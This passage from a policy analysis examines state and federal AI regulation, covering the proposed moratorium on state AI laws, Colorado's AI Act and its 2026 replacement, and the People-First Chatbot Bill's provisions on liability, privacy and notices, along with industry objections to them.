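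Williams and Winters argue that regulation can reward careful companies. A company that spends time testing its system for accuracy and bias currently risks losing the market to one that doesn't, and a rule that applies to both removes this disadvantage. Thierer, in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, replies that a patchwork of state rules would reduce competition and the number of new businesses. Large companies can usually spread the cost of lawyers and audits over more customers, so they could get most of the benefit from a rule meant to help careful firms. Williams and Winters answer that most laws exempt smaller companies. Such exemptions help, but the one in H.B. 1331 covered only certain small deployers, not startups selling high-risk software. Their argument also depends on enforcement, because careful employers still pay more if most employers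 can ignore a law like New York City's.

In *1,000 AI Bills*, Frazier and Thierer (2025) counted 1,000 AI bills in just over four months and warned that the resulting patchwork of laws could undermine American innovation. Williams and Winters respond that many of these bills only set up task forces or fund government use of AI, and that others apply to a single industry. They add that Congress can learn from states that try different approaches.

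Maryland's 2025 session fits their description, since the two demanding bills failed and the workgroup bill passed. The number of bills is a poor measure of the burden on companies, because most bills fail, but the concern about a patchwork doesn't depend on that number. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) notes that a company operating nationally has to follow separate AI rules in California, Texas, Illinois and other states. AI Frontiers acknowledges that such differences can be inefficient and costly, but says it knows of no clear case in which obeying one state's AI law made it impossible to obey another's.

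Colorado's 2024 AI Act, the first state law of its kind, was the main example for both sides. Williams and Winters call it narrow because it applied only to automated systems used in life-altering decisions, not to spell-checkers or shopping recommendations. The law did cover a narrow range of decisions, but many employers, landlords, lenders and hospitals make them. Williams and Winters also say companies had to do very little under the law: tell people about the system, explain decisions, manage risks and assess impacts. Governor Jared Polis, who had signed the act, supported a multi-year federal pause on state AI laws, according to AEI.

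Williams and Winters add that companies would not need a separate compliance system for each state, because other states were mostly copying Colorado. Williams's own work in Maryland makes this less convincing. Colorado's act was built around a duty of reasonable care, which EPIC had asked Maryland's Senate to remove from S.B. 936. If states had followed EPIC's advice, their laws would have been stronger but less alike.

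Their last argument is that Congress was taking away state protections without replacing them. For more than 25 years, EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America had asked Congress for a comprehensive privacy law without getting one, and they saw no reason to expect better on AI. They also quote Representative Jay Obernolte, a supporter of the bill, who said he wanted the moratorium to last "months, not years," although the bill set it at ten years.

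The moratorium's supporters said it would give Congress time to write a national framework. Thierer also pointed out states could still pass rules that don't single out AI. Williams and Winters don't mention this exception, which makes the moratorium look broader than it was. Still, EPIC's Maryland testimony suggests why general laws might not be enough. Someone rejected by an opaque system may not know that a company used AI, and would struggle to prove that a protected trait caused the rejection.

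In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill.

### Colorado and Congress since the vote

Colorado's original act never took effect. Legislators tried and failed to rewrite it in 2025, and delayed its start date from February to June 30, 2026. The AI company xAI challenged it in court, and a federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, 2026, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). On May 14, Polis signed a replacement, S.B. 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. Williams commented in October 2026 on the draft rules for this replacement, which covers automated decision-making.

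The new law applies when an automated tool "materially influences" a consequential decision. Companies must still disclose their use of such tools and keep records, but the law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

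This undercuts the claim that the 2024 act required very little of companies. Williams and Winters had presented its requirements, including impact assessments, as modest, but Colorado's legislators dropped the assessments. Even the act's sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, told CBS News (2026) that it was "pretty aggressive." But no company ever had to comply, so nobody knows what compliance would have cost, and the repeal followed heavy industry criticism as well as the lawsuit. The claim about the act's scope has held up better. The replacement still centers on consequential decisions, and the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) expects it to apply broadly across them.

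Events have supported the article's prediction about Congress more clearly. Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads*, urged a House subcommittee that September to set a national framework promptly. In December 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which targeted state AI laws that the administration considered excessive. But an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and in July 2026 *Regulating AI* (2026) still described the country as having no coherent national framework. If the moratorium had passed, states would have been unable to enforce their AI laws for at least its first year, with no federal framework in their place. The moratorium might have put more pressure on Congress to act, as its supporters could argue, but Congress had gone decades without passing a comprehensive privacy law.

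## The model chatbot bill she co-wrote

Williams wrote the People-First Chatbot Bill with Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America and Brendan Bouffard, a staff attorney at the children's advocacy group Fairplay. Their organizations released it on December 9, 2025. They had already shared it with lawmakers in several states, Williams said in Privacy Daily's *Advocates Target AI Chatbot Privacy Concerns With ‘People-First’ Model* (2025). By late January, more than 70 organizations had endorsed it and Representative Monique Priestley had introduced it in Vermont, according to EPIC's *Broad, Diverse Coalition Backs New People-First Model Chatbot Bill* (2026). Legislators in seven states had introduced it by July, according to Fairplay's *People-First Chatbot Act Introduced in US House* (2026). None of the versions that Williams or EPIC testified for appears to have become law.

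The current text of the *People-First Chatbot Bill* dates from June 2026, when Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) revised the safety rules and some of the privacy rules. They don't say who drafted which part.

### What counts as a chatbot

The bill defines a chatbot as any AI, algorithmic, or automated system that generates text, audio, images or video in a way that simulates conversation. That includes ChatGPT, an airline's customer service bot, and probably a talking character in a video game. A provider is anyone who creates a chatbot, distributes it or makes it available. If a shop puts another company's chatbot on its website, both businesses are providers.

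The preface explains that the bill covers all chatbots and protects users of all ages because recent lawsuits allege serious harm to adults as well as children. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Fryc, 2026) counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills in 2026, and *The Chatbot Moment* (FPF, 2026) reports that their definitions vary widely. Some cover only *companion chatbots*, which simulate a friend or partner.

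### Chat logs, advertising and training

The bill defines a *chat log* as what the user enters and what the chatbot produces in response. It would bar providers from using chat logs to decide whether to show someone an ad, which product to advertise or how to present the ad, even with the user's consent. A provider could still show every user the same hotel ad, but could not target people who had just asked about hotels.

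The bill would let a provider train its models on an adult's inputs with that person's consent, but never on the inputs of someone it knows or should know is under 18. The provider would have to ask for consent separately from its terms of service, and refusing could take no more steps than agreeing. It could not charge people more or give them worse service for refusing. Testing a model for safety, or changing it to fix a known risk, would not count as training.

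The bill would bar providers from selling chat logs or keeping them for more than five years, unless the law required it. It would also bar them from profiling users' emotional vulnerabilities beyond what was needed to fulfill a user's request. Government agencies would need a wiretap warrant to demand the logs.

One clause in the model bill is broader than the bill's summary suggests. It would require a provider to get a parent's consent before processing the chat log of a child under 13 or 18, with each state choosing the age. Processing includes any use of the data, so the chatbot could not answer a child's question without that consent. A state that chose 18 would in effect require parental permission for anyone under 18 to use a chatbot.

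### Notices and risk assessments

The bill would require providers to tell users that they are not talking to a human. This notice would have to appear before the first output, every hour after that, and whenever a user asks, and be at least as large as the largest other text on the screen. The bill would also bar providers from describing chats as confidential, or implying that an output comes from a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, or is equivalent to that professional's advice.

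The June text requires providers to assess three kinds of risk. The first is a *covered harm*, meaning death, a suicide attempt or a psychiatric emergency that needs urgent treatment. The others are *emotional dependence*, such as relying on a chatbot as a main source of emotional support, and *compulsive usage* that significantly affects activities like sleep or work. The attorney general would choose the metrics.

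These rules changed considerably from the January version by Winters and colleagues:

| | January 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Monthly | No fixed interval |
| Publication of safety information | Monthly | At least quarterly |
| Duty to reduce risks | Any risk the attorney general's rules require, for all users | Disable features that create an unreasonable risk, for minors only |
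| Limits on profiling | Personality and behavior | Emotional characteristics and vulnerabilities |
| Longest storage of chat logs | 10 years | 5 years |

The most important change is to the duty to reduce risks. If a feature made users dangerously dependent on a chatbot, the provider would have to turn it off for a 17-year-old but could leave it on for a 19-year-old if it assessed and published the risk. The bill's strongest safety rule no longer covers adults, though its privacy, notice and liability rules still do. Williams and her co-authors give no reason for the change. A specific duty that protects only minors may be easier to defend in court than an open-ended duty to everyone.

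### Liability and damages

The bill would make a provider liable for any injury its chatbot caused a user, even if the provider took all reasonable care and never dealt with that user directly. It also classifies chatbots as products, so plaintiffs would no longer have to argue in each case that product liability law applies to software.

EPIC compares a dangerous chatbot to a charger that starts a fire or an airbag that fails. Winters (2026), in *Testimony of the Consumer Federation of America*, made the comparison with a dryer that has a faulty heat sensor and said companies should answer for leaving out "simple and foreseeable safeguards." These products are all defective, and ordinary product liability law usually requires an injured person to prove a defect. The model bill has no such requirement for injuries to users. A court might read one into the clause that calls chatbots products,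 but as written, the rule is stricter than the comparisons used to promote it suggest.

The rule is narrow in that it covers only injuries to users. Bouffard told Maryland legislators about a Connecticut man who, according to police, killed his mother after ChatGPT generated claims that she had tried to poison him. The mother was not the user, so her family would have to rely on other law.

People could also sue over privacy and notice violations without proving a financial loss, but the bill treats the two very differently:

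- **Privacy violations:** $5,000 for each violation, or the user's actual damages if those are greater. If each use counts as one violation, a provider that uses someone's chat log for advertising three times owes $15,000.
- **Notice violations:** $5,000 in total, or actual damages if greater. A provider that misses three notices owes $5,000, and one that misses 300 still owes $5,000.

The difference grows quickly with the number of users. A provider that used one million people's logs once each could owe $5 billion if they all sued and won. The bill doesn't define what counts as one violation, so a court would have to decide whether choosing ten ads during one conversation costs $5,000 or $50,000. Courts could add punitive damages for reckless and knowing violations.

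Only public officials could enforce the risk assessment rules and the duty to disable features for minors. A parent could sue if a risky feature injured their child, but not just because the provider left it on.

### Two Maryland versions

Delegate Lily Qi and Senator Katie Fry Hester, who had sponsored Maryland's 2025 bills on high-risk AI, introduced versions of the model bill in February 2026. Qi's was H.B. 1250 and Hester's was S.B. 827. Williams testified in person for H.B. 1250 on March 3 and for S.B. 827 on March 12. Unlike with the 2025 bills, she supported both without asking for amendments.

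The Maryland bills kept the model's broad scope, strict liability and hourly notices but changed other provisions, according to the text of H.B. 1250 in the Maryland General Assembly's *Consumer Protection and Product Liability* (2026). They omitted the model's $5,000 awards. Users could recover their actual damages, and for a knowing violation a court could add punitive damages of up to three times that amount. The special rule on training with children's data stopped at age 13, and a parent could waive it. The bills also banned chatbots capable of giving advice that requires a license, whereas the model bans only misleading claims about who is giving it.

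Williams's written testimony for H.B. 1250 focused on data (EPIC, 2026). She described a teenager who tells a chatbot about disordered eating and then sees an ad for a weight-loss drug. She also argued that companies use sensitive information to make chatbots manipulative and to encourage unhealthy attachments.

The advertising example is a good argument for the privacy rules, but those rules would do less to prevent deaths like those supporters described at the hearing. Bouffard testified about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who started using ChatGPT for homework and died by suicide in April 2025. According to Bouffard, the chatbot's replies had encouraged him to isolate himself from his family. That account doesn't involve advertising or the sale of data. Bouffard argued that the ban on profiling would reduce emotional attachment, but a chatbot can produce harmful replies from the conversation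 alone, so the liability and risk rules matter more in cases like this one.

Williams's testimony for S.B. 827, also published by EPIC (2026), was nearly the same, but she added that a subcommittee of the Maryland Cybersecurity Council had unanimously endorsed the bill. EPIC sits on that subcommittee, so the endorsement wasn't fully independent.

Neither bill got out of committee. Maryland General Assembly records show no action on S.B. 827 after its hearing, and PolicyRisk's *Consumer Protection and Product Liability* (2026) lists H.B. 1250 as still in committee.

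### Her edits to H.B. 952

A third Maryland bill, H.B. 952, covered only companion chatbots. It had 13 Democratic and seven Republican sponsors and passed the House 123 to 4 on March 21, according to LegiScan's *MD HB952* (2026). Williams testified before the Senate Finance Committee five days later and asked for major amendments, EPIC (2026) reported.

In the written testimony, Williams and her EPIC colleagues Megan Iorio and Suzanne Bernstein warned that parts of the bill could violate the First Amendment. EPIC (2026) objected to restrictions on outputs that "relate to" self-harm or "concern" sexually explicit conduct. The first phrase could cover a message urging someone not to hurt themselves, and the second could cover sex education. EPIC proposed restricting outputs that "encourage" self-harm or "direct or induce" a minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. It reasoned that these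 would be safer for a state to regulate because a company is unlikely to claim such messages as its own speech.

EPIC also thought some of the bill's wording was too vague. The bill referred to outputs "likely to elicit emotional responses," and EPIC pointed out that a forecast of sunny weather could please one person and disappoint another. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to some extent to the June model bill, which limits profiling of "emotional characteristics" without defining the phrase. The model bill does define emotional dependence and give examples, so that term is less vague.

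EPIC also asked for advertising limits, tests every six months and a broader definition of a companion chatbot. LegiScan lists no action after the Senate hearing. But the House vote shows that one of the model's ideas could win broad support in a narrower bill. According to the Maryland General Assembly, the version the House passed also treated chatbots as products for liability purposes.

### Illinois, South Carolina and Congress

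Representative Jennifer Gong-Gershowitz introduced Illinois H.B. 5044 on February 10, 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *Chatbot Provider Liability Act*, 2026). It included the model bill's liability rules but not its privacy or notice rules. The House returned the bill to its Rules Committee on March 27 (Illinois General Assembly, *HB5044*, 2026). Williams testified for it on May 4, calling it a step toward "justice for people who have suffered severe harm" (EPIC, 2026).

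South Carolina's S. 896 was a fuller version. EPIC (2026) submitted testimony for it in April, when a Senate subcommittee was considering it.

Representatives Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Greg Casar of Texas, both Democrats, introduced the federal People-First Chatbot Act, H.R. 9619, on July 9. EPIC (2026) said they based it on the model bill. Williams said in a statement that the act "tackles the root of the chatbot problem" by protecting users' data and making companies accountable (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Reps. Foushee, Casar Introduce Legislation to Protect Children and Americans’ Privacy*, 2026).

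The federal version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), has a narrower definition, which excludes software that gives only contextual replies and cannot discuss topics outside a narrow purpose. It would also give users a right to have their chat logs deleted and let customers who reach a company's chatbot ask for a human located in the United States.

The federal bill sets higher damages than the model. Three uses of a chat log for advertising could cost a provider up to $30,000, if each counts as a violation, and three missed notices up to $10,000 in total. Unlike the model, the federal bill also lets people sue when a provider fails to disable a dangerous feature for a minor. They would get actual damages plus at least $50,000. That minimum would rise to $100,000 if the failure caused emotional dependence or compulsive use, and to $250,000 if it caused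 a covered harm. The bill would preserve state laws that protect users at least as well, which is consistent with EPIC's position on preemption.

| Bill | Relation to the model | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland H.B. 1250 | Full version | House hearing, March 3, 2026 |
| Maryland S.B. 827 | Full version | Senate hearing, March 12, 2026 |
| Maryland H.B. 952 | Separate bill on companion chatbots | Senate hearing, March 26, 2026 |
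| Illinois H.B. 5044 | Liability rules only | Hearing, May 4, 2026 |
| South Carolina S. 896 | Full version | Senate subcommittee, April 2026 |
| H.R. 9619 | Full version with a narrower definition | In a House committee |

PolicySoup's *H.R. 9619 (119th)* (2026) lists the federal bill as being in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. The bill will expire if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

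### What opponents said

The industry groups that opposed H.B. 1250 objected first to its breadth. Chamber of Progress pointed out that it would cover bots that tutor math or track packages. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major film studios, wanted to limit it to chatbots that remember users, ask unprompted emotional questions and sustain personal conversations. The Entertainment Software Association (ESA), which represents video game publishers, said hourly warnings would interrupt games whose players already know the characters are artificial.

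Raine's case is a strong reply to the film studios, because ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot and might not meet all three of their conditions. But it doesn't address the game publishers' objection or justify the same rules for a package tracker. EPIC accepted exemptions for game characters and customer service bots in its edits to H.B. 952, and the federal definition would probably exclude many of these products. The model bill still has no such exemption, and Williams and her co-writers have not given an adequate reason to cover them.

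On liability, CCIA argued that a chatbot's output depends on endless variations in what users type, so a company could do everything right and still have to pay. Chamber of Progress called the duty to prevent injury "effectively an absolute guarantee." The technology trade group NetChoice (2026) opposed the Illinois bill, saying existing fraud and negligence laws were enough.

Williams and her co-authors can reply that users must still prove causation, and that companies are better placed than users to test for danger and insure against it. Negligence can also be hard to prove when the company holds most of the evidence. But none of this explains why a provider should pay when its chatbot had no defect, and EPIC's testimony has no adequate answer to that objection. H.B. 1250 mentioned lawsuits over design, manufacturing and marketing defects, but listed them separately from strict liability.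 Requiring proof of a defect would resolve most of the objection and fit the comparisons to chargers and airbags.

The free speech objection came mainly from the ESA, which argued that courts don't hold publishers strictly liable for the ideas in books, films or games. Williams told both Maryland committees that the bill "does not restrict or regulate any content or expression." Ben Yelin of the University of Maryland, who also supported H.B. 1250, similarly described it as regulating product safety and data, but cited no case.

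Williams's description fits the limits on advertising and training, which govern what companies do with data. It is wrong about the Maryland ban on licensed advice, which restricts what a chatbot can produce. It is incomplete on liability, because a company that must pay for injuries caused by a chatbot's words has to change those words. EPIC's testimony on H.B. 952 contains a better argument, that companies are unlikely to defend messages encouraging suicide as their own expression. But the liability rule isn't limited to such messages. A game studio would claim its characters' dialogue as its own expression, and EPIC has no adequate reply for that case. The model does include a clause to keep the rest of the law in force if a court struck down one part.

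Several smaller objections have better answers:

- **Free services:** CCIA said the advertising ban would remove the main source of income for free chatbots. The bill allows ads that don't rely on chat logs, so this is overstated, but neither side estimated how much money those ads would bring in.
- **Useful advice:** Chamber of Progress feared that chatbots could no longer explain a hospital bill. The Maryland ban covered only advice that a person would need a license to give, which should leave most explanations alone. The boundary is less clear for something like a lease, and the model avoids the problem by banning only misleading claims.
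- **Monthly tests:** TechNet argued that nobody can test an unlimited range of conversations every month. The June model dropped the monthly schedule, but the federal bill still has it.

CCIA mainly complained that businesses had just adapted to Maryland's new privacy law and would now need different consent procedures for chatbots. Williams presented the bill as an extension of that law but did not address the cost of following both.

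Chamber of Progress also warned that special rules for minors would push companies to check everyone's age and collect more personal data. None of the bills explicitly requires age checks, but a provider is responsible if it "should know" that a user is a minor, and checking ages is an obvious way to reduce that risk. The June revision probably increases the pressure, because providers would have to disable features for minors that adults could keep. The federal bill limits what providers can do with a minor's age, but neither it nor the model bill specifies how to identify minors without collecting more data from adults.
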